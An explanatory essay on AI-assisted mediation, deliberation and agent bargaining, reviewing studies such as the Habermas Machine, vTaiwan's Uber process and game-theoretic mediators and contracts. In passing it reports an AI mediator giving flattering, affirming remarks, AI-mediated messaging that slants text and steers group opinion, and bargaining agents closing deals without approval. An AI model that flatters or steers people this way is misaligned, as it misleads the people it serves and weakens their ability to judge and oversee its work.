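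1. after seeing the algorithm's result;
2. after an explanation of how the algorithm defined fairness, and a table showing everyone's points and who got what;
3. after each person had tried out changes to the division and the group had discussed whether to adopt any.

The explanation of the rules did not raise perceived fairness. The table had mixed effects, since seeing everyone's points could show that a division was fairer or less fair than it had looked. The chance to change the result consistently improved perceived fairness. Some groups found a division they preferred, and people who tried to improve on the algorithm's division discovered how hard it was to please everyone.

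Every group went through the steps in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of control from the effects of a friendly discussion and the passing of time. The stakes were also low, since people find it easy to be generous with chocolate.

Outcome control is also a limited remedy because, if a group keeps changing a division until everyone is content, there are no losers left whose consent is needed. The control that makes a result feel fair can also give people a reason to enter false preferences, as with school trades in Amsterdam.

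### A vote that everyone lost

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied people who lost and could not change the result. They asked 181 American crowd-workers to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestically. Whichever way people voted on a proposal, they then learned that the decision had gone against them.

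The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to talk to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives, work and views earlier in the study. Separately, they randomly assigned about half to use a visual display before learning each result. The display showed other people as avatars, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. Unlike the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a group might agree on, the display did not look for common ground.

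The table compares each group with people who got neither the interview nor the display. Effects are in standard deviations, and the last column combines the separate effects and their interaction.

| Measure | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Trusted the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Willing to adhere to the decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
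| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The display clearly raised trust and understanding, but its effect on willingness to adhere was smaller and less certain (p = 0.06). It raised answers to the most direct question, whether people would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with, by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from no effect. It also did not measurably change support for the policies.

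The interview made people feel heard, as research on voice would predict, but it also weakened the display's effect on trust. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when they lost. One of them said, "When it went my way... they must have listened," and would not have felt heard if the decision had gone the other way.

The study did not impose a $30 minimum wage on anyone, and participants gave their answers in the same session. People who had seen neither the display nor the interview were told only the majority's decision, so almost any account of how others had voted might have looked good by comparison. No group read a short written explanation instead.

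### Informing people or placating them

The researchers fixed each decision in advance and chose the profiles in the display to match it. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd whose average predicted support was about 41 out of 100, while opponents saw one that averaged about 63. The people and recordings were real, but the balance of opinion shown depended on what the viewer wanted. This ensured that the researchers had losers to study, which is reasonable in an experiment, but it also means that the display raised trust in a vote that had not decided anything.

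Participants who saw the display agreed more strongly that they understood how the decisions were made, by 1.11 points on a seven-point scale. They were mistaken, because nobody had told them that the decision would always go against them. One participant who had not seen the display came closer to the truth by complaining that the process was "rigged". Another, who had used the display, wondered whether the percentages were real until they heard their own recording among the others.

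Participants learned from the display why others held the opposite view, and rated them as more rational and more worthy of respect. A voter who hears a nurse describe staff shortages, for example, has a better idea of what is at stake. But the display seems to have increased confidence both in the other side's reasons and in the vote count, even though knowing those reasons doesn't show that the votes were counted properly.

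An experiment could test whether such a display informs people by showing one group an accurate sample of opinion with a genuine result, and another group a slanted sample with a false one. If both groups trusted the process equally, the display would be placating them, at least about the procedure. A public body could reduce this danger by publishing all the responses and letting an outsider check the sample. Several participants asked for similar safeguards, such as a vote tally or a trustworthy seal of approval.

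This worry predates AI. Esaiasson and colleagues quote the legal scholar Robert MacCoun's warning that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". Their results suggest that the danger is smaller for ordinary policy decisions, since changing the procedure did so little to make losers comply. But a display that can calm people with little effort is still tempting to an authority that expects a decision to be unpopular.

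In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute between roommates by talking for about ten minutes with either an AI system or a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. But 37 per cent of the AI's messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 19 per cent of those from a professional. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important. The sample is too small to prove that flattery made anyone stubborn. Still, trust rose about equally in both groups even though the conversations differed, so a trust score is a poor measure of whether a mediator has helped. Bergen and Kraus later reduced the AI's affirming remarks to 17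 per cent by changing its instructions.

### Mediators who cannot impose a decision

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reported an experiment with 164 people who played an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. A language model played the angry buyer. The two sides argued by text about a refund, an apology and the bad reviews they had left each other. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Sellers earned up to $3 extra depending on the deal they reached, and nothing extra if either side walked away.

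| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in how many disputes ended without a deal. The AI reduced the sellers' negative emotions, which another language model scored from the text, while the human mediators had no significant effect on them. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. When the two sides cared about different issues, and so had most to gain from a trade, the AI appeared to help them reach better deals, but that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

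A trained mediator might have done much better than these volunteers, and a human buyer might have behaved differently from a language model. More important here, a mediator can only suggest terms. A seller who disliked the AI's proposal could refuse it, so everyone who settled had agreed to the actual terms. Hale and Gratch did not measure whether anyone would accept an imposed decision. Losers might resent an AI's decisions as an arbitrator even if it is good at calming people as a mediator.

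### Choosing first and losing afterwards

The argument from prior consent concerns people who choose a human or an AI to settle a dispute, promise to accept the decision and then lose, as the roofer or the builder might after accepting the American Arbitration Association's AI rules. None of these experiments reproduces that situation, because the participants agreed only to take part in research.

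People who choose an AI probably trust it more to begin with, so comparing losers who chose an AI with losers who chose a human would not show whether the choice itself affected acceptance. A better experiment would ask all participants which they preferred. Among those who preferred the AI, it would give the AI to some because they had chosen it and assign it to others regardless of their choice. Any difference in acceptance between the losers in these two groups would come from having made the choice. It would also help to measure acceptance by actions that cost money, such as paying what the award requires or spending part of their earnings on an appeal.

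The result is hard to predict. People may feel bound by a choice they made themselves, and those who picked the AI have little reason to complain that it was forced on them. But Fulay and colleagues' interviewed participants had also been more personally involved in the process, and the display did less to make them trust the process when they lost.

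## AI-mediated deliberation and the step from a statement to a binding decision

An arbitrator usually decides between claims that the parties have already made, but a group that wants a common policy first needs someone to write one. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses language models to draft statements that all members of a group might endorse. Its designers tested it with thousands of people in Britain, none of whom had agreed to be bound by the result.

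### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The designers named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions gain legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion. Participants never talk to one another. Each deals with the system alone, as the parties to a dispute sometimes do with a mediator who meets them separately. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure for a group of about five people and a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

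1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model uses all the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
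6. Each person writes a critique of it. The program uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants say whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

All this takes about 15 minutes. People vote only on statements that have won a simulated election, so someone whose preferences the second model predicts badly may never see the statement she would have liked best. When the designers removed parts of the system to test their importance, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

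### Why the voting rule matters

Suppose five people own the flats in a building and disagree about letting them to tourists. They have three statements to choose from:

- A: owners may let to tourists all year.
- B: owners may let to tourists in summer, and the group will review the results.
- C: owners may not let to tourists.

| Owners | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
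| Three | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A beats B by three to two and beats C by three to two, so A wins. (If no statement beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest link.)

Now suppose the owners give each statement two points for a first place and one for a second. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. B also wins if the aim is to avoid giving anyone their last choice.

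Owners who agreed to let a program find their common ground might have expected B, but the Schulze method would give them A, even though each rule is reasonable and nobody has lied or changed their mind.

The designers chose the Schulze method partly because a language model may write the same idea several times. If the program offered three slightly different versions of A, and each of A's three supporters preferred a different one, B would win a simple count of first choices with two votes, because each version of A would get only one. Under the Schulze method, one of the versions of A would still win.

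A 2022 predecessor of the system combined scores for how much each person was likely to agree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that adding up scores assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate. They also point out that organizers could choose a rule that gives minorities more influence. The five owners would find it easier to agree on such a rule before they knew who would be in the minority.

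### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each group as the mediator, who earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals. They also wrote shorter statements, but participants still endorsed the system's statements more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters thought the system's statements were clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

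The critiques helped. People preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, groups also ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions secretly written without them, so they were not favouring the revised statements just because more work had gone into them.

Discussion through the system also brought people's views closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Average agreement rose by about 8 points, and in one set of groups the proportion that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement didn't change among people who only read one another's opinions. However, views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the improvement may come from having a mediator rather than from AI.

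To see how the system treated minorities, the researchers used another language model to place each text on a scale between the two sides. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The weights measure where a statement lies between the two sides, not whether the minority could accept it as a policy.

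Two hundred people chosen to represent the UK population met online in groups for an hour a week over three weeks. All the groups discussed the same nine questions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

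### Larger groups and later trials

The finding about minorities may not hold for larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several language models on 1,000 opinions at a time, about tariffs and about how AI is changing people's lives. Every model's summaries were worse at representing people who considered their opinion a minority view than at representing everyone else. The models wrote ordinary summaries, without the simulated election or the critiques that helped minorities in the Habermas Machine.

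Small groups may not need much help from AI. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charity. They were as satisfied without an AI facilitator as with one, and felt about equally heard. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes another study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI facilitated it. If such people stay away, a summary of the deliberation will leave out their views, even if it is fair to everyone who took part.

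A biased system could also do more harm than a single slanted summary. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) finds that when people exchange views through an AI system that slants what they write, the bias grows as the exchange continues.

American governments already use AI to process what residents write. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) mentions Engaged California, a state programme that first dealt with rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and Fort Collins, Colorado, which analysed more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg warns that a summary can present a real split as broad agreement without participants or even organizers noticing. A resident who suspects this may be unable to prove it, like the builder who thinks an arbitrator signed an AI's draft unread. Weinberg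 recommends showing people how the system classified their comments and letting them report mistakes.

### If the owners had promised to accept the winner

In the 2024 experiments, a participant who disliked the winning statement could ignore it. If the five owners instead sign a contract to adopt whatever statement wins, and A wins, the two who ranked it last have to accept tourists all year.

The contract gives everyone a reason to be less honest. Under the points rule, the three owners who want A can falsely rank C second. A then gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4, so B, the compromise that would have won, comes last. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that any voting rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards a false ranking, unless it relies on chance or lets one person decide.

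People may also gain influence over the Habermas Machine's statement by submitting insincere opinions and critiques. Critiques gave the minority more weight even when nothing was at stake. If the statement were binding, an owner might write a harsher critique than she believed, and her neighbours might do the same. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people are sincere, and that nobody knows whether they would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

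A binding statement must also be precise. All five owners might endorse "Lettings should respect the needs of residents", but they couldn't work out from it whether they may let a flat in March. Somebody would have to interpret it, as UMA's token holders had to interpret "suit". Endorsing a statement also isn't always consent to a policy, because people may endorse it only because they think it describes the group's disagreement fairly, as the 2024 paper notes.

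The language model could write a rule that nobody had proposed, such as allowing lettings if a tenth of the rent pays for a new lift. An owner who had promised to accept any winning statement would be bound by this rule, though she had never imagined it. The obvious protection is a final vote on the exact text, because anyone who votes for it has consented to the rule itself and not just to the method of choosing it.

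But the owners would then have to decide how many votes the text needs. If the vote must be unanimous, one owner can block the text, and most groups in the experiments still disagreed after their discussion. If three votes are enough, the other two owners are bound only by their earlier promise. The final vote makes that promise unnecessary only for the owners who vote yes.

### What the designers think it can add

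The designers do not propose binding anyone in this way. In the 2026 paper they write that the system "is not intended to produce binding policies on its own", and that people should be free to criticize, change or reject its drafts. They suggest that political parties or countries might use it to negotiate a text, but only if all of them agree first, and perhaps only early in the talks. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) also want AI to support public discussion but stay "at arm's length from formal democratic decision-making".

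The designers think the system's main advantage is that it works quickly and could include far more people than a meeting can. It writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes for groups of five and could not have combined a thousand opinions. But the designers also expect problems with large groups. A statement that a thousand people can endorse may have very little content, and nobody can easily check whether the program has invented some of the opinions behind it.

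One of their solutions is to work in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

This makes the process easier to check, but it can distort the result. If each stage adopted the majority's position, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. Randomly assigning people to tables would make such an extreme result very unlikely, and a system that writes compromises might avoid it. But if the result were binding, people would have a reason to influence who sat where.

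The designers also note that private mediation gives participants, who never meet, little chance to build trust or empathy, which may matter when they have to carry out a policy together. They add that the 2024 version did not check facts, so it could turn mistaken opinions into a mistaken statement.

### Whether agreement should be the goal

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that these limits come from a narrow idea of democracy built into the design. For each question, participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate statements, and always alone. They never have to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. The process treats their preferences as formed outside it and looks for the text that will win the most support. It also has to end in an agreed statement, so a group cannot finish by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable.

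The claim about preferences is only partly right, because participants' views did change. But they changed after people read a statement written by a program, not because other participants had answered their arguments. Palomo Hernández also describes the system as maximizing the group's total approval. That fits the 2022 predecessor better than the version in the 2024 experiments, which used the Schulze method.

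The designers answer the complaint about agreement by saying that "common ground" can include a clear account of a dispute, such as a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. This is reasonable in principle, but they trained the system to produce statements that people endorse, and people may endorse a vague statement more readily than an accurate description of their disagreement.

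The system's designers acknowledge that participants do not argue with one another. In their surveys, people often reported learning about other views and almost never felt pressure to adopt one. The designers leave open whether people need personal contact to accept a policy in the long run. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the experiments never measured whether participants came to trust or respect one another more. He fears that people will regard the system as neutral and stop questioning what it writes, which would make it a "consensus machine".

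Scholars also disagree about what Habermas meant. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe argues that Habermas did not make consensus the purpose of discussion. On this reading, a real discussion requires people to be open to agreement, but they need not reach it. Palomo Hernández interprets Habermas in much the same way and adds that a democratic decision must always remain open to challenge.

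That requirement still allows binding decisions. The owners could adopt a rule for one summer and discuss it again in the autumn, just as a parliament can repeal a law that everyone must obey in the meantime. But it is a reason not to treat the system's statement as the group's final view. The two owners who lost may have had a good argument that nobody had to answer, and they should have a chance to make it.

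### A list of statements that represents every large group

Any single statement may leave some people out. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed a method that instead produces a short list of statements and guarantees some representation to every sufficiently large group whose members share a view.

Suppose n people want a list of k statements. The method assigns each person to one statement on the list, with as close as possible to n/k people for each. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, is that there is no group of at least n/k people, no possible statement and no score t for which both of these are true:

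- everyone in the group would rate that statement at t or higher;
- everyone in the group rates the statement they were assigned below t.

With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members. If 20 people would all give 4 out of 5 to a statement not on the list, at least one of them must have been assigned a statement that he or she rates 4 or higher.

The method first finds the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. The guarantee follows from the round in which the first of the 20 dissatisfied people is assigned a statement. All 20 are still waiting at that point, so the method could choose the statement they all rate at 4. The statement it does choose must therefore have a twentieth-highest rating of at least 4, so everyone assigned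 to it, including this person, rates it at 4 or higher.

The other 19 may do worse, because they are too few to count as a group by themselves. The guarantee does not cover a view shared by only ten people. The proof also assumes that the program can find the best possible statement and predict exactly how everyone would rate it, but a language model can only approximate both. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people still felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five statements the program produced.

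A list of five statements is a good way to report what people think, but the owners need one rule for their building. When the list has only one statement (k = 1), the guarantee applies only to a group that includes everybody. It then excludes a statement only if some alternative's lowest rating would be higher than that statement's highest rating, so nearly any statement passes. The method protects groups by giving them separate statements, so most of the protection disappears when the owners have to make a single decision.

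### What Taiwan promised about Uber

An authority can promise to respond to the result of a deliberation instead of asking participants to accept it. Taiwan tried this in 2015, when the ride-hailing company Uber was letting people without taxi licences carry passengers in their own cars. According to Shareable, the government worked with g0v, a network of civic-minded programmers. g0v had launched vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online and in person.

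vTaiwan used Polis, a program much simpler than the Habermas Machine. People wrote short opinions and voted on those of others, but could not reply to them. The software grouped people who voted alike and identified opinions that different groups shared. On the page inviting people to take part, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the organizers explained that they were not counting heads, and that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point. A later analysis on the same page compares several ways of choosing a few comments to represent the discussion, and each brings out different voices. As with the flat owners' rankings, the "consensus" depends partly on the method.

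Accounts differ on how much the government had promised. The organizers told participants only that they would ask the transport ministry to respond and then decide whether to open another stage of discussion. Paula Berman, quoted in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, wrote that Polis was used "in a binding manner", because the government had agreed either to reflect the consensus in the legislature or to provide an explanation. Even on Berman's account, the government could reject the consensus if it explained why, though this was still a stronger commitment than Boston's families got from their survey.

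The ministry and Uber both took part in the discussion. Audrey Tang, who helped run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, explained that the organizers then asked everyone involved for promises, and that overlapping promises could become a bill. Tang said there would be "no legalization" until the promise was met, and UberX, the service that used private cars, stayed illegal in the meantime.

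In December 2016 the ministry was still demanding that Uber accept regulation and pay for tax and insurance. The Taipei Times (2016) predicted that a newly amended law would make it hard for the company to keep its drivers. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later, working with licensed car-rental companies.

The companies made their promises after the discussion had produced its results. Tang recalled that Airbnb, in a similar process, encouraged its members to join and then accepted every point of consensus. A company that does this has consented to particular rules, so holding it to them doesn't require the argument from prior consent. But it could also have refused, and the government would then have had to rely on its ordinary power to make and enforce laws, which it needed anyway to regulate the drivers and passengers who had never taken part.

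A government that promises to respond to people's recommendations may also adopt only some of them. Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, reports that Ireland's new drugs strategy was clearly influenced by a citizens' assembly on drug use but follows its recommendations "only halfway". No AI mediator was involved, but a better-written statement would not have obliged the government to do more.

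Mehr Demokratie also describes a process in Forest, a municipality in Brussels, where randomly selected residents are developing proposals for redesigning a square before a vote. An AI system could help such a group write its proposals without anyone agreeing in advance to accept them. Residents who distrusted the system could read the finished text and vote against it. If they lost, they would be bound by a local vote in which they had an equal say, even if they had never agreed to let AI draft the proposal.

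## AI agents that bargain under rules their principals accepted

Some people now let AI agents bargain for them, unlike the flat owners, who could read a draft rule and vote on it themselves. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, the AI company had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then made 186 deals without asking anyone to approve them, including one that left a man with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

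An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. If two agents each do the best they can for their own principal, both principals may end up worse off than necessary. Researchers have proposed several kinds of rules that principals or their agents could accept beforehand to prevent this.

### A mediator that acts for whoever joins

Suppose two delivery firms share a loading bay. Each firm's agent can keep to a timetable (cooperate) or send vans whenever it likes (defect). Each firm gains 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its firm gains 6 and the other gains nothing. Each firm gains more if its agent defects, whatever the other agent does, so both defect and each firm gains 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

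Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed adding a mediator, a program that makes the move for any agent that asks it to. In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), Tennenholtz illustrates this with the payoffs above. If both agents use the mediator, it cooperates for both, but if only one does, it defects for that one.

| First agent | Second cooperates | Second defects | Second joins |
|---|---|---|---|
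| Cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Joins | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

An agent never does worse by joining than by cooperating or defecting alone, and it does better if the other agent joins too. Both agents therefore have good reason to join, and when they do, each firm gains 4.

The mediator cannot force an agent to join, but once an agent joins, it cannot take its move back. One of the firms might later complain that it could have got a payoff of 6 by defecting at the last moment. This complaint is weak because the other agent joined only on the understanding that no one could defect that way.

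Agents may reject a mediator that simply maximizes their total reward. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside agents that were learning to play. Some agents refused to join because the mediator's aims differed from their own, or because they could do better by exploiting the agents that had joined. The researchers solved this by adding constraints to make joining worthwhile for each agent, much like the participation constraint in the violin sale. They also found that the mediator could achieve more when agents had to join for longer at a time, so that an agent that joined for ten moves, for example, could not leave at the third because the plan had turned against it.

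In the loading-bay example, a firm that stays out gets a payoff of 1, the same as it would have had without a mediator. In other games, a mediator could threaten outsiders with a worse outcome than they would have had without it. An agent's decision to join would then be poor evidence that its principal had gained.

### Contracts that change what an action pays

Agents can also keep control of their moves and agree on payments that make cooperation worthwhile. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Before they play, the agents sign a contract under which any agent that defects pays the other 1.5.

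Under the contract, a lone defector gets −1.5, and so does the agent it defected against. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other agent does. It yields −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both agents are willing to sign because they expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

Payments can also win the consent of an agent that would otherwise lose by helping. In one of the simulations, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. Each moment of delay costs the ambulance 100 and each car 1. The cars have no reason to make way unless they are paid, and the ambulance can easily afford to pay them.

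Christoffersen and his co-authors proved that rational agents will always reach the highest possible total reward under these conditions:

- Every agent knows the whole game, including the other agents' rewards.
- The contract can detect who departed from the plan.
- Payments can be as large as necessary.
- One particular agent proposes the contract, and any other agent can veto it.

The violin buyer and seller could not rely on this result, because neither knew what the violin was worth to the other. The result can also fail if two agents can propose contracts, since each may use its proposal to put itself in a better position to reject the other's.

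The proof implies that the proposer keeps the entire gain, which raises a fairness problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a signing fee of 1. The other agent would then end up with −2, the same as if it had refused, while the proposer would get 0. The other agent has freely accepted a contract it understood, so under the argument from prior consent it has no grounds for complaint. But the proposer gets the whole gain only because it made the offer. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who want fairer results could limit the payments, though this might lower the combined payoff.

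The researchers tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the groups reached full cooperation. Ordinary training worked less well in harder problems, such as one where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The researchers then had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. In the harder problems, these agents together nearly always did at least as well as a single program trained to control all of them. But the researchers wrote the form of each contract, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

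Both ideas also work with language models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four dilemmas. The models consistently defected when they played once with no special rules. Contracts and mediators led to the most cooperation. Repeated play helped much less when partners kept changing. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so a principal can benefit from these rules without a generous agent.

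### Improving a result without predicting it

In the loading-bay example, both firms can see that 4 each is better than 1 each. Two sides find it harder to agree when each expects to win. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

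| Aliceland | Bobbesia: demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and get −3 each.

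The countries could agree to take 1 each, but a country that expects its representative to win 2 will refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) that each side has reason to claim it expects to win, even if it doesn't expect to, because the claim strengthens its bargaining position.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose changing both representatives' instructions. Neither may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of demands as if it were war, worth −3 to each side. A country's new instructions apply only if the other country gives matching ones. The representatives face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs, but a clash no longer leads to war.

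| What the representatives do | Countries' payoffs under the old instructions | Payoffs under the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

This is a safe Pareto improvement, because each country does at least as well as under the old instructions, however the representatives resolve the conflict. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, the old instructions would lead to war one time in sixteen, and the new ones raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can sign without knowing these odds or agreeing on them.

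The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that always gives them a lower payoff than some other action, and removing such actions does not change what they do. Second, they play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

Names sometimes matter in practice because people often coordinate on an option that stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that such context doesn't affect the representatives' choices, and accept that the second assumption may not apply when it does. For example, a language model might be more cautious about "war" than about a "clash of demands" with the same payoffs.

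The representatives must also act on the payoffs in their instructions. If they acted on the countries' real payoffs, each would always demand the desert, because without armies a demand yields 1 instead of 0 if the other side also demands it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side doesn't. Both countries would then get 1, so a country that would have got 2 under the old instructions would be worse off for having signed.

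If the assumptions hold, the agreement avoids several problems with prior consent. Aliceland and Bobbesia can both be right to sign even if they hold incompatible beliefs about who will win, like the sisters who each expected the housing-need program to favour her. Unlike Teresa's risky medicine, the new instructions never leave anyone worse off. If Bobbesia ends up with 0, it has no reason to regret signing, because it would have had 0 anyway.

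This safety can rule out agreements that would raise both players' expected payoffs. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, suppose one player gets 4 and the other gets 0, and each is equally likely to get the 4. If they agreed to take 3 each, their expected payoffs would rise from 2 to 3. No safe improvement can achieve this, because the player who would have won 4 would lose 1. As in the violin sale, the players have to risk regret to get the larger gain.

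### What a safe improvement leaves unfair

Bobbesia can still ask why it should get nothing. The new instructions preserve the result of the old contest except when both sides demand the desert. If Aliceland usually wins because it makes more convincing threats, it will keep winning, now without any risk of war. Bobbesia is no worse off, but that doesn't show that the original division was fair.

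The improvement can also be one-sided. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study agreements in which players may pay each other, and give this example, with Player 1's payoff first.

| What the players do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Neither dares | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Player 2 gains nothing in any row, and no other agreement of this type would give Player 2 more. Player 2 is therefore indifferent between signing and refusing.

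When several safe improvements are available, the players have to bargain over which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever one the other side demands, since in many cases every option benefits both. In simulations with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements larger and much more common, but tended to make choosing between them harder.

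In another version, described in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the agents' programs renegotiate only when their usual choices would have clashed. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines agreements that rely on promises whose breach can be detected afterwards. Neither approach shows that the starting point was fair.

### Who consented when the agent signed

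Aliceland and Bobbesia chose their representatives' new instructions themselves. A firm that agrees to use a purchasing agent, however, might not have agreed to the rules the agent accepts, because the agent might sign a contract or join a mediator that nobody at the firm has heard of.

In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) distinguishes control over a decision from authorization to make it. Farzulla's principle is that "no entity should be bound by a commitment it did not authorize", with each party's standing weighted by its stake. Suppose three firms have stakes of 5, 3 and 2, and the two larger ones agree to a rule. They hold 80 per cent of the total stake, which would satisfy a two-thirds majority, but Farzulla's principle requires the third firm's consent too.

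Farzulla also warns against treating a lack of resistance as consent, since people may be unable to leave or may have too much to lose by objecting. He proposes a formula for the friction a decision causes, but in the paper's tests a model that treated the factors separately predicted results better. The distinction between control and authorization does not depend on that formula.

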